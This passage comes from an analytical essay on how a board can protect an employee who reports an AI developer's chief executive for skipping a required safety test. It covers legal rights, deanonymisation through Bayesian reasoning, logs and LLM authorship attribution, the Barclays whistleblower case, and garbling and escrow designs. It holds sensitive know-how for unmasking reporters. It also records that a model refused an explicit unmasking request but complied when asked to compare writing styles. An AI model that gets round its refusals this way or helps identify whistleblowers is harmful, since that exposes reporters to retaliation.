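The secrecy kept Altman from stopping the discussions, as Sutskever wanted, and the four directors were able to act. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever described a similar period of concern at the 2026 trial. If the board had been friendlier to Altman,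 a memo to every director might well have ended the effort to remove him.

However, Sutskever had also kept the memo's claims from people who could have checked them. The memo described events involving several executives, including Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, but he relied on Murati's account of those events. He did not speak to either man, and said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the people named in the memo. The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but Sutskever did not talk to the directors about following this up and did not know whether anyone had. Some of Murati's evidence was first-hand. She testified by video at the 2026 trial that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth. But she had heard about some conversations only from others.

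The directors dismissed Altman without giving him a chance to respond. The law firm WilmerHale later criticised them for this, for not conducting a full inquiry and for not giving important stakeholders advance notice, according to OpenAI's published summary of the firm's review. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

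The directors then had to defend their decision to people who were hearing of it for the first time. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Within days the directors agreed to reinstate him, and all of them except D'Angelo left the board.

The lack of notice was only one cause of this defeat. Employees had shares whose value depended on the company's survival, and Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow Altman. A week's warning might have let Altman organise the same resistance sooner. The directors' more avoidable mistake was to keep the accusations secret without using the time to test them. They could have hired an outside investigator, copied the relevant messages and interviewed the main witnesses before confronting Altman, although each interview would have raised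 the risk of a leak. Stronger evidence might have helped them explain the decision to the staff.

Nobody asked a court whether Altman or Brockman had a right to see the memo. A memo from one director to three others might not count as a company record, and once Altman returned, he had little reason to sue over it. The case is good evidence of the practical benefits and drawbacks of withholding, but not of whether an accused director has a legal right to see the report. Unlike the evaluator, who has to rely on the channel, Sutskever was a director himself and could choose his readers.

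### Fairness and false reports

An accused chief executive has good reasons to want to know what the accusation is. Even a false accusation can end a career, and the accused is often the person who can most easily disprove it. The directors also benefit from hearing the executive's response before they act, since wrongly firing the executive would harm the company.

Sutskever made a similar point against his own memo. He testified that he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". An employee who reports through a hotline often has only part of the story, and the investigator may be unable to fill in the rest without asking the accused.

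The board can fairly wait to tell the chief executive about an accusation until the investigator has secured the evidence. The chief executive can still answer fully if they learn the specific accusation, see the important documents and have enough time to respond before the board decides. A short delay does little harm to an innocent chief executive, but it becomes unfair if the company imposes discipline in the meantime or lets an unresolved accusation influence pay and promotion for months.

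### European data-protection rights

In the European Union, an accused executive has legal rights to this information even without a board seat. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a report about a named executive is that executive's personal data. A company that gets such data from someone else must normally tell the executive within a month. The executive can also ask for a copy, ask where the data came from and have errors corrected.

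The regulation lets a company delay notifying the accused while telling them would seriously impair the purpose of handling the data, for example because they could destroy evidence. The right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, including the reporter's. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers lets member states restrict the accused's data rights for as long as necessary to stop attempts to obstruct the investigation or discover who reported. The details vary by country, and the company should be able to justify each month of delay.

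The directive treats the reporter's identity differently. It requires the reporter's explicit consent before anyone beyond the authorised staff is told who they are. OpenAI promises its European employees the same protection. The main exception is disclosure that the law requires in an official investigation or court proceedings, including to protect the accused's right to a defence. The accused still keeps the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard.

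These rules would generally not apply if the evaluator, the chief executive and the people handling the report all worked in California for a company based there. But since 2023, California's privacy law has let employees, including executives, ask what personal information their employer holds about them. It too has exceptions that protect legal claims and other people's rights. A chief executive could ask under this law if a request as a director failed, although how the law applies to hotline reports is largely untested.

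### Withholding the accusation for a time, and the name for good

The company should treat the accusation and the evaluator's identity as separate pieces of information. The chief executive eventually needs to know the accusation to answer it, but rarely needs to know who made it. In the fictional case, the investigator might need a week or two to copy the chief executive's messages and the testing records. The chief executive could then receive a written allegation that they ordered a particular model into wide internal use on a particular date without the required test. They could answer every part of it without knowing who reported it.

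The written allegation should be based on the evidence rather than the evaluator's report. If the investigator has found the order in the chief executive's messages, the evaluator's report adds little, and its wording or choice of details may identify the evaluator. For the same reason, the other directors should keep the original report out of the papers they eventually show the chief executive.

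Delaware law does not guarantee that the evaluator's name will stay secret for good. A committee's files are clearly protected only while they are necessary to its work, and a dismissed chief executive may sue and demand them. In the FairXchange case, Laster wrote that directors who leave the board keep their claim to privileged material from their time on it, unless one of the recognised limits applies. An agreement or committee charter should therefore state that a reporter's identity remains confidential after the inquiry ends, although a court might not always enforce this. An anonymous report is safer because the company has no name to disclose.

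The hardest case arises when the evaluator is the only witness, for instance to a spoken order that left no record. The chief executive could then fairly argue that they need to know who the witness is to challenge the account. The directors would have to ask the evaluator for permission to reveal the name, find other evidence or accept that they cannot prove the allegation. The directors should seldom face this choice over a skipped test, because other employees also knew of the order and the missing result would leave a gap in the records.

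## How a chief executive can work out who reported

The chief executive may identify the evaluator even if the case manager withholds the report, the investigator is discreet and the other six directors refuse every request for the file. The chief executive knows who else knew about the skipped test and who complained about it, and can watch what happens at the company afterwards.

### Twelve suspects

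The pool of possible reporters is everyone who, as far as the accused knows, could have made a given report. In the fictional case, the pool has twelve members. If the chief executive learns only that one of them has reported, each has a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of being the reporter.

Earlier objections are often the most telling clue, because many people raise a problem openly before they turn to a hotline. OpenAI encourages this in its policy, which describes AI safety concerns as often best raised through normal business channels and offers the Integrity Line to people who are uncomfortable with those channels or think an issue needs more attention. Suppose one of the twelve told the chief executive at the time that the framework required the test. The chief executive might judge this objector six times as likely to report as each of the other eleven. With a weight of 6 for the objector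 and 1 for each of the others, the total is 17, so the suspicion on the objector is 6/17, or 35%.

A further clue multiplies the objector's weight. For example, an investigator's question might reveal that the report discusses a flaw in the monitoring system that the objector often brings up. If the chief executive thinks this clue five times likelier if the objector wrote the report than if anyone else did, the weight rises from 6 to 30. The total is now 41, and the suspicion on the objector is 30/41, or 73%. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. A chief executive would more likely do it by instinct.)

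The chief executive can also use clues to rule people out. If the company's records show that seven of the other eleven never opened a file that the report evidently relies on, only the objector and four others remain as suspects.

| What the chief executive knows | Suspicion on the objector | Suspicion on each remaining person |
|---|---|---|
| One of the twelve reported | 1/12 = 8% | 8% |
| One of them had objected earlier | 6/17 = 35% | 6% |
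| The report raises the objector's favourite topic | 30/41 = 73% | 2% |
| Seven of the others never opened the file | 30/34 = 88% | 3% |

The weights are invented, and a real chief executive could easily get them wrong. Anyone who heard the objector talk about the monitoring flaw could have repeated it in a report, so the clue may justify a factor much smaller than five. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the twelve reported. If one of them told a friend on another team who then made the report, the chief executive is looking in the wrong group.

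Even at 73%, there is a 27% chance that the objector did not write the report. If the evaluator is one of the quieter eleven, the objector may take the blame instead. That helps the evaluator but hurts the company, because it teaches people not to object openly.

A promise not to retaliate does little to enlarge the pool of people who could have made a report. An Anthropic employee who described the company's reporting channel online in 2024 acknowledged this problem for reports that only one person could have made. The employee knew of no remedy beyond strong commitments against retaliation and asked for suggestions.

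### Timing, questions and access logs

The twelve probably did not all learn of the order on the same day. If the investigator starts asking for testing records on a Monday, the chief executive can rule out anybody who first heard about the order on Tuesday. If the first question comes two days after a heated meeting, it also draws attention to the people who lost the argument. The evaluator could make the timing less revealing by waiting a few weeks, but the untested model would be in use all that time.

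An investigator can hardly ask about a fact without revealing that they know of it, and the more specific the question, the fewer people could have told them. Any of the twelve people could have prompted the question "Did anyone test this model before wide internal use?", but "What did the testing manager say after Thursday's meeting?" points to those who were there or heard about it from them. An investigator who interviews the other eleven people and skips the evaluator, because the evaluator's account is already on file, has also almost identified the evaluator as the source. Investigators can disguise some of this, but doing so takes time and effort.

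Company computers usually record who opened, copied or printed a file, and often which web pages an employee visited. OpenAI tells employees that it has no way to access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. That assurance is about the line itself, so an employee who opens the reporting page on a work laptop may still leave a trace on the company's network. Using a personal phone would be safer. The evaluator has a harder time avoiding a record of opening the testing records, because they needed to check that the result was missing. But evaluators open those records as part of their ordinary work, so the log is more useful for ruling out people who never opened them than for proving who reported.

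A chief executive would normally have to ask security staff for these logs. The request creates a witness and often a written record, which could later help the evaluator.

### Recognising an author by their writing

If some of the report's text leaks, the chief executive can also compare it with the twelve people's writing, which language models have made much easier. A leak is quite possible, since the other officers probably receive the report itself and may forward it.

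In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them from the web. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

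The ICML result is worrying for the evaluator, who belongs to much the same profession as the reviewers. A chief executive would also have a shortlist of twelve, which the model did not have. But the models did best with authors whose writing was well represented in their training data. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a similar pattern in informal tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model named the journalist Kelsey Piper from each of several unpublished 150-word snippets, but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) adds that the model recognised text she had written in high school and in genres she had never published in.

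Even if the evaluator who wrote the report has published nothing, an employer can compare it with years of its employees' messages. The evidence on this method is mixed. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on news articles, using measurements such as sentence length and range of vocabulary. Half of the test articles were by the suspects and half by others. With 500 earlier articles by one suspect, the system scored 0.827 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed matches and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With only ten earlier articles, it scored 0.674. With ten suspects, the situation closest to the chief executive's, it scored a poor 0.363. These scores may understate the risk, because GPT-4.1 is far weaker than current models and news articles tend to follow a house style. A chief executive who is sure that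 one of the twelve wrote the report also doesn't have to rule out outsiders.

Small models can be very bad at identifying an author. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on blog posts. The best of them picked the right author 43% of the time among three candidates and 8% among fifteen, barely better than guessing. This is weak reassurance, because the models received only a label for each candidate and no writing samples. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment that did provide samples, in which GPT-4 scored 84% and Mistral, a small open model, scored 11%. The head of a large AI developer would have access to the strongest models, including unreleased ones.

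As a rough calculation, suppose such a tool has writing samples from all twelve people, picks the right author 55% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly. It then picks any particular innocent person about 4% of the time, so it is about 13 times as likely to pick someone if they wrote the report as if they did not. If it picks the earlier objector, the probability that this person wrote the report rises from 35% to 88%. If it picks one of the quiet eleven, that person becomes the main suspect, at 46%.

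Code can also identify its author, so a test script attached to the report could reveal who the evaluator is. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a system that picked the right programmer out of hundreds about two-thirds of the time, using one sample of each person's code.

The evaluator can disguise their style by having a model rewrite the report. In Zhang and Zhang's experiment, a simple paraphrase lowered the single-suspect score only from 0.827 to 0.762. A rewrite that targeted the features that had identified the author lowered it to 0.561, close to chance. The evaluator should not use the employer's own model for this, because the company may keep a copy of the conversation.

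Rewriting does not remove facts, which can identify a person just as well. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on the forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from the accounts. Their system worked in four steps:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, such as jobs, interests and places.
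2. A search compared the summaries and found the 100 most similar accounts for each LinkedIn profile.
3. Stronger models picked the likeliest match and checked it.
4. The system used the model's stated confidence to decide whether to name anyone.

Among about 89,000 accounts, the system found 45% of the 987 people, and 99% of the matches it named were correct. An older method without language models found 0.1%. These people had originally linked their two profiles themselves, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. Pool size mattered surprisingly little. With the accuracy of its guesses held at 90%, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. A whistleblower who is one of twelve colleagues the chief executive already knows has far less anonymity than someone in either pool.

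### When withholding reveals the report

Withholding a report can itself alert the chief executive. Their copy of the quarterly papers may skip from case 14 to case 16. A general counsel who used to talk freely about new cases may become evasive, or the board may hold an unscheduled closed session.

Suppose the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance in any quarter that someone has reported them, and that the board would hold an unscheduled closed session 60% of the time after such a report and 5% of the time otherwise. If they see the board hold one, the chance that a report exists rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. The chief executive already thinks there is a 35% chance that the earlier objector made the report if there is one, so the chance that the objector has reported them is now 57% × 35%, or 20%. That is only a hunch, but it may be enough to make the chief executive start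 asking questions.

### Barclays in 2016

Jes Staley became chief executive of the British bank Barclays in December 2015 and sat on its board. The following summer, he twice told the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter that was partly about him. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank supervisor, explained its fine in a *Final Notice* (2018), which recounts these events with dates.

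On 21 June 2016, a director received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone claiming to be a long-term shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and Staley's handling of concerns about that person at a previous employer. The compliance department opened a whistleblowing case. The writer said they had sent copies to other directors but not to Staley, yet he had a copy by 23 June, when two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it.

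On 24 June, a similar letter arrived at a Barclays office in New York, this time from people who described themselves as employees. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, reports that they signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group, the division the new executive had joined. The signature made the letter more credible, but it also allowed any reader to narrow the search for the senders to that division.

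Staley thought that former colleagues outside Barclays had probably written both letters, and that they were attacking his friend and his hiring strategy. He left the employees' letter alone because the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect it, but on 28 June he asked the security team to identify the author of the shareholder letter. The PRA pointed out that this could have led him to the employees as well, since he suspected that the same people had written both.

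The next day, the heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised him not to try to identify the authors. He accepted this and the security team stopped. On 8 July, compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the shareholder letter as a whistleblowing report, and on 11 July he told the security team that he had clearance to continue. According to Hamblin's harsher summary of the New York regulator's findings, the head of the whistleblowing team had told Staley days earlier not to look for the authors, and had come away thinking that he agreed.

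A Barclays employee in the United States used outside contacts to learn when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it cost. According to Hamblin, these contacts included a federal postal inspector, who had heard that the letter was a threat to the bank and involved a possible crime. The security team then tried to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not get the footage and had not identified the author. Staley asked whether there was any way to reply to the author, and learned that there was not.

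The board learned of the search only in early 2017, when someone reported Staley for it. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* notes that his chief of staff had attended the June meeting, knew of his plan in July and raised no objection. The New York regulator also criticised the directors for failing to keep Staley out of the investigation. The bank's controls at the time did not cover allegations against senior management.

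The PRA fined Staley £321,230, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, fined him another £321,200, according to its *Final Notice* (2018). The £642,430 total was about 14% of his annual pay, and according to Hamblin, Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity. He was still chief executive when they fined him. The FCA announced that Barclays would have to report to both regulators every year until the end of 2020 on allegations against senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In December 2018, New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018).

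Staley's staff did not identify the letter's author because they had only an envelope and some postage to work from. A chief executive with twelve suspects, all employees, would have a much easier task and might not need to involve anyone else. Barclays' own investigators found the allegations in both letters unsubstantiated. An accused executive may sincerely think that a report is malicious and that finding its author serves the company.

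### Bans on searching for the reporter

British regulators fined Staley for trying to identify a whistleblower, even though he did not identify or punish anybody. California has no comparable rule for AI developers, since SB 53 does not explicitly ban such a search. An employee could argue that a company that routinely tries to identify whistleblowers fails to provide the "reasonable" anonymous process the act requires, but a single search by an executive might not prove that.

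OpenAI's October 2024 policy stated that "OpenAI Personnel are prohibited from seeking out the identity" of someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI defined its personnel to include officers, so the ban applied to the chief executive. The January 2026 revision omits the ban, though it may survive in an internal document. The revision does commit OpenAI to asking follow-up questions in a way that preserves anonymity and, for AI safety concerns, to respecting a request for anonymity.

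The new policy might still cover a conspicuous search for whoever reported. OpenAI defines retaliation to include adverse action "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns in good faith", and gives isolating an employee as an example. If the chief executive had security staff question all twelve people about who had talked, the evaluator could argue that this was retaliation. Quietly checking the access logs would be much harder to fit into the definition.

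In the example, the chief executive reaches 35% from memory alone, and a ban would not prevent that. A ban would make it riskier to pull the logs or give a leaked paragraph to a model, and it would give a security officer a good reason to refuse to help. Models do not reliably refuse to help identify an author. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 typically refused an explicit request to unmask an author but often complied when asked to compare the text's style with that of known authors.

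### Proving that the chief executive knew

If the chief executive dismisses the evaluator, section 1107.1(g) requires the evaluator to show that retaliation for the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal before the company has to justify it.

Withholding the report makes it harder to prove that the chief executive knew the evaluator had reported. This would be easy to prove if the company had openly given the chief executive a report with the evaluator's name on it. A chief executive who did not know about the report cannot have dismissed the evaluator for making it. The case log the company kept to protect the evaluator would therefore become the best evidence for the defence, because it shows that nobody sent the chief executive the report.

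The evaluator would then need indirect evidence that the chief executive suspected who had reported. A dismissal a week after the first interviews would help, as would a request for the access logs or a message in which the chief executive speculated about the "leaker". Staley's messages to the security team are the kind of record that could decide such a case. A chief executive who became 73% sure by thinking it over in private would leave no such record. Once the investigator has put the allegation to the chief executive, the chief executive can no longer deny knowing about the investigation, but can still deny knowing who started it.

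This is a drawback of withholding, but probably not a reason to abandon it, because most employees would rather keep their job than have a strong case after losing it. The company can reduce the problem by requiring staff to record any attempt to identify a reporter and to tell an independent director about it.

An evaluator who objected openly before reporting is easier to identify, but the earlier objection can also help them in court. In the text on FindLaw, section 1107.1(a) protects disclosures to "a person with authority over the covered employee", not just anonymous reports. A covered employee who told the chief executive that skipping the test would break the framework may therefore already have made a protected disclosure, provided they had reasonable cause to believe it. The chief executive could not plausibly deny knowing about that disclosure.

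### Punishing the wrong person

The chief executive might also punish somebody who reported nothing. Section 1107.1 bans retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information and does not mention employees whom the company only suspects of doing so. Read literally, it does not protect a suspected employee who never raised the matter with anyone.

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, is broader because it also forbids retaliation based on the employer's belief that an employee has disclosed information or may disclose it. The statute covers all employees, and SB 53 leaves it in force. An engineer fired because the chief executive wrongly thinks they reported the skipped test could therefore have a claim.

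LawAI notes, however, that section 1102.5 covers reports of legal violations but not reports of a danger that breaks no law. A report of the skipped test is covered because failing to follow the framework violates SB 53. An employee wrongly suspected of reporting a catastrophic but lawful risk might not be protected. It is also unclear how strong a suspicion has to be to count as a belief. A chief executive who sees a 35% chance that the objector reported thinks it more likely that someone else did. The words "may disclose" could cover firing the objector on that suspicion if the aim was to stop them from talking later, but an employee should not rely on this.

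### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Employees judge these risks partly by what happens to their colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny this. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations as their jobs required and were not the source of a recent press leak. Wang had opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says she did so by accident, because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and that she told the executive within minutes.

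Neither side claims that the three had used the hotline or that anyone had leaked a report of theirs, so the case does not show whether OpenAI protects its anonymous reporters. It is some evidence about fear of reprisal, because the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, although people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. The researchers also complained of rumours about a memo to the board, which they had no chance to answer because nobody at OpenAI had raised the rumours with them. An employee whom a chief executive silently suspects of reporting would also have no chance to answer.

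## Investigating without revealing that anyone reported

If a board investigates its chief executive only after somebody reports them, the chief executive can infer from any investigation that there was a report. Economists have proposed garbling, which means adding randomness to reports or investigations so that an investigation does not prove that anyone reported. The theory is persuasive and a field experiment supports part of it, but garbling works best with many informants and many possible targets, and a company has only one chief executive.

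### How a threat silences an informant

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a game between an overseer, a person who might misbehave and an informant who would know about it. In the fictional case, these are the board, the chief executive and the evaluator. The game runs as follows:

1. The board commits itself to two probabilities: how often it will investigate after a report, and how often it will investigate without one.
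2. The chief executive, who knows both probabilities, decides whether to misbehave and threatens to punish the evaluator if the board investigates.
3. The evaluator sees what the chief executive did and decides whether to report it.
4. The board sees whether there is a report but cannot verify it. It then investigates with the probability it promised.
5. The chief executive sees whether the board investigates, but not whether anyone reported, and carries out the threat if it does.

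Suppose the board investigates after every report and at no other time. The evaluator can then be sure of avoiding punishment by staying silent. If the chief executive's threat keeps the evaluator silent, there is no investigation, and the chief executive never has to punish anyone. A severe threat is therefore no more of a burden to the chief executive than a mild one.

Investigating even when no one has reported weakens the chief executive's threat to punish an evaluator who reports. The evaluator gains less by staying silent, because the chief executive may punish them anyway. To carry out the threat, the chief executive must also sometimes punish an employee who obeyed, and so lose a useful colleague and risk a lawsuit.

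The board should not always investigate after a report either, as some simplified arithmetic shows. Let *p* be the chance of an investigation after a report and *q* the chance without one. Suppose the evaluator gains *G* from an investigation that their own report brought about, gains nothing from any other investigation, and loses *R* in punishment whenever there is an investigation. Reporting is then worth *p*(*G* − *R*) and silence is worth −*qR*, so the evaluator reports if *G* is greater than (1 − *q*/*p*)*R*. If *p* is 90% and *q* is zero, any punishment worse than *G* silences the evaluator. If the board raises *q* to 20%, the punishment has to exceed about 1.3 times *G* to do so, and if the board also lowers *p* to 40%, it has to exceed twice *G*. Chassang and Padró i Miquel write that overseers who are too responsive to information shut down communication.

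In this version, only the ratio of *q* to *p* affects the evaluator's choice, which suggests a way to introduce such a policy. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), presenting *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, describe starting with little enforcement and making reports less revealing until people are willing to complain, then scaling up enforcement while keeping reports equally revealing. If complaints later fall, the likely reason is less misconduct, since informants have no more to fear than before. An overseer needs many cases to learn this, and a board with one chief executive may see only a few reports in a decade.

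### What an investigation implies

In the model, the chief executive punishes the evaluator after any investigation, as threatened. A real chief executive may prefer to judge first whether anyone reported. Suppose someone reports in 10% of quarters, and the board investigates in 90% of those quarters. If nothing else triggers an investigation, an investigation proves that someone reported. If the board also investigates in 20% of the quarters without a report, then 9% of all quarters have both a report and an investigation (10% × 90%), and 18% have an investigation but no report (90% × 20%). The probability that someone reported, given an investigation, is then 0.09/0.27, or one third.

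The table extends the example. Its last column uses the earlier estimate that, if one of the twelve reported, there is a 35% chance it was the person who had openly objected.

| Chance of a report this quarter | Investigated if there is a report | Investigated if there is none | Chance that an investigation follows a report | Suspicion on the objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 35% |
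| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 18% |

The 50% rows are more realistic for the evaluator. A chief executive who has just ordered staff to skip a required test, in front of twelve people, knows that a report is much more likely than in an ordinary quarter. If they put the chance at 50%, an investigation raises it to 82%, even though the board investigates in a fifth of quarters without a report. If the board investigated equally often with or without a report, an investigation would not add to the chief executive's suspicion, but their estimate would still be 50%.

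This cover is also expensive. With a 10% chance of a report each quarter, the board would receive about four reports in ten years but carry out about eleven investigations, about seven of them without a report.

### Garbled answers in two garment factories

The best evidence that garbling makes people more willing to report comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its plants by phone, with a response rate of 63%. They asked whether the worker's direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of three changes to an ordinary survey:

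- **Hard garbling.** The survey software always recorded a "yes" as a "yes", but changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this to the worker beforehand.
- **Rapport building.** The interviewer first chatted with the worker about subjects such as family and hobbies.
- **Less identifying information.** The interviewer did not ask for the worker's production team or the supervisor's name.

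A worker whose answer leaked could blame the software for the "yes". The researchers could still estimate what share of workers had really said yes, because they knew the software changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes". If 26% of the recorded answers were "yes", for example, the estimate would be (0.26 − 0.20)/0.80, or 7.5%.

Garbling increased reports of all three kinds of mistreatment. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2024 presentation. The last column is calculated from the 2023 estimates, using a formula from an earlier draft by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022).

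| Mistreatment | Said yes when asked directly | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | Chance that a recorded "yes" is the worker's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (0.4 to 8.7) | 44% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 (0.7 to 8.1) | 23% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 (1.0 to 8.6) | 29% |

In the paper's main estimates, reporting rose by 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. These increases are so large partly because few workers reported either when asked directly. The estimates also have wide ranges, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The other two changes had no clear effect overall. Rapport building may have made women more likely to report sexual harassment and men less likely, possibly because all the interviewers were women.

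The experiment tested what people would tell an interviewer, not whether garbling protects them from retaliation by a boss. According to the 2022 draft, leaks existed only in the respondents' minds. The researchers also assumed that nobody falsely accused a supervisor, and they could not check the answers against what had happened. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) is the registration for a larger trial that addresses some of these limits. The plan is to survey 5,377 workers in three to five factories with different rates of garbling. The survey includes a question about fatal accidents, which garbling should not affect. If garbling raised those reports too, some of the extra complaints in the first experiment might also be false. The registration, last updated in January 2026, gives no results.

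The software has to do the garbling. In an older method, randomised response, the worker secretly rolls a die and, if it lands on certain numbers, says "yes" regardless of the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no". Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, conclude from theory and laboratory experiments that organisations cannot systematically rely on this method, but that hard garbling, which the software does, improves survey quality even after people learn how it works.

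A garbled survey would do little to reveal one skipped test. Suppose an AI developer asked the twelve people whether they knew of a breach of the safety framework, and randomly changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". If nobody said yes, the developer would record an average of 2.4 "yes" answers. If only the evaluator said yes, the average would be 3.2, and the board could not tell the difference. The method can measure how common a problem is among thousands of workers, but the evaluator needs someone to act on a single answer.

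Garbling reports also limits what the company can do to the accused. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that garbled reports could justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their year more thoroughly, but that firing the manager would require additional investigation. That investigation would again show the manager that someone may have complained.

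### Holding a report until somebody else comes forward

Another way to protect the first person to speak is to use an escrow. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that a trusted intermediary hold an accusation and forward it only under conditions set in advance, such as a second accusation against the same person. They discuss using it for corporate whistleblowing as well as sexual harassment. An employee who would not accuse a chief executive alone might do so if the accusation would be forwarded only once a colleague had made one too.

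Good measurements of working escrows are hard to find, but the Bangladesh survey suggests how often a second accusation would arrive. Among teams where at least one worker reported threats, only 17% had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. An escrow that waited for two matching accusations would have left most of these reports unread. The researchers surveyed only about seven workers per team, so they may have missed other victims. A broader definition of a match would also produce more matches. In the 2022 draft, 57% of the teams with a report of any kind had a second worker who reported some form of mistreatment. An escrow for reports about executives should therefore match on the person accused and not require the same offence.

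The evaluator is in a better position than these workers, because twelve people know about the same order. If each independently had a 10% chance of filing a report, there would be a 72% chance of at least one report and a 34% chance of at least two. An escrow would then release the reports in just under half of the cases in which anyone filed one. The twelve people's decisions are probably not independent, since one person's courage or fear can influence the others, and the escrow itself might persuade more of them to file.

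Requiring several accusers can also change how offenders behave. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a system that adds up accusations about separate offences to decide whether someone committed at least one of them. In the model, when the punishment is severe, witness reports become almost uninformative and offences are frequent. This is partly because an offender can avoid creating too many witnesses at once, so someone who has seen one offence has less reason to expect another witness to support them. This is less of a problem when twelve people have seen the same offence, but a chief executive could still give the next improper order to one person in private.

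When an escrow releases its reports, the chief executive may learn that at least two people made them. With twelve suspects, the average suspicion on each rises from 8% to 17% or more. However, two accusers can support each other's accounts, and punishing both would be more conspicuous. The wait is a greater drawback, because the untested model stays in use while the first report sits in escrow. The evaluator could set a deadline after which the intermediary forwards the report anyway, but the evaluator would then be the only accuser.

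### The limit on protecting a single report

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, work out how much an auditor can respond to reports without exposing the people who make them. AI developers are one of their motivating examples. In their model, an auditor repeatedly chooses which of several organisations to audit. The organisations see every choice and know the auditor's method, but don't see the reports. The auditor must ensure that adding or removing any one report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most a fixed amount, δ (delta). Watching the audits can then raise an organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether someone made a particular report by at most δ/2.

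By this standard, the earlier example gives the evaluator little protection. A report raises the chance of an investigation from 20% to 90%, so δ is at least 0.7. If the board wanted a δ of 0.1, a report could raise that chance by at most ten percentage points. This limit applies to any method, because the chief executive learns about the report from the same change in the board's behaviour that makes the report useful.

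Several reports together can have a much larger effect. Richter and Kusner first consider an auditor who usually picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. They prove that this auditor misses the most-reported target almost as often as one who ignores the reports, with a difference of at most δ. Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each target and audits the target with the highest noisy count.

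Suppose such an auditor chooses once between two targets, one of which has no reports, with δ at 0.1. By Richter and Kusner's formula, if the other target has one report, the auditor chooses it 57% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. If it has twelve, the auditor chooses it about 98% of the time. The method would therefore work well if all twelve people who know about the skipped test reported it, but would do little if only the evaluator did.

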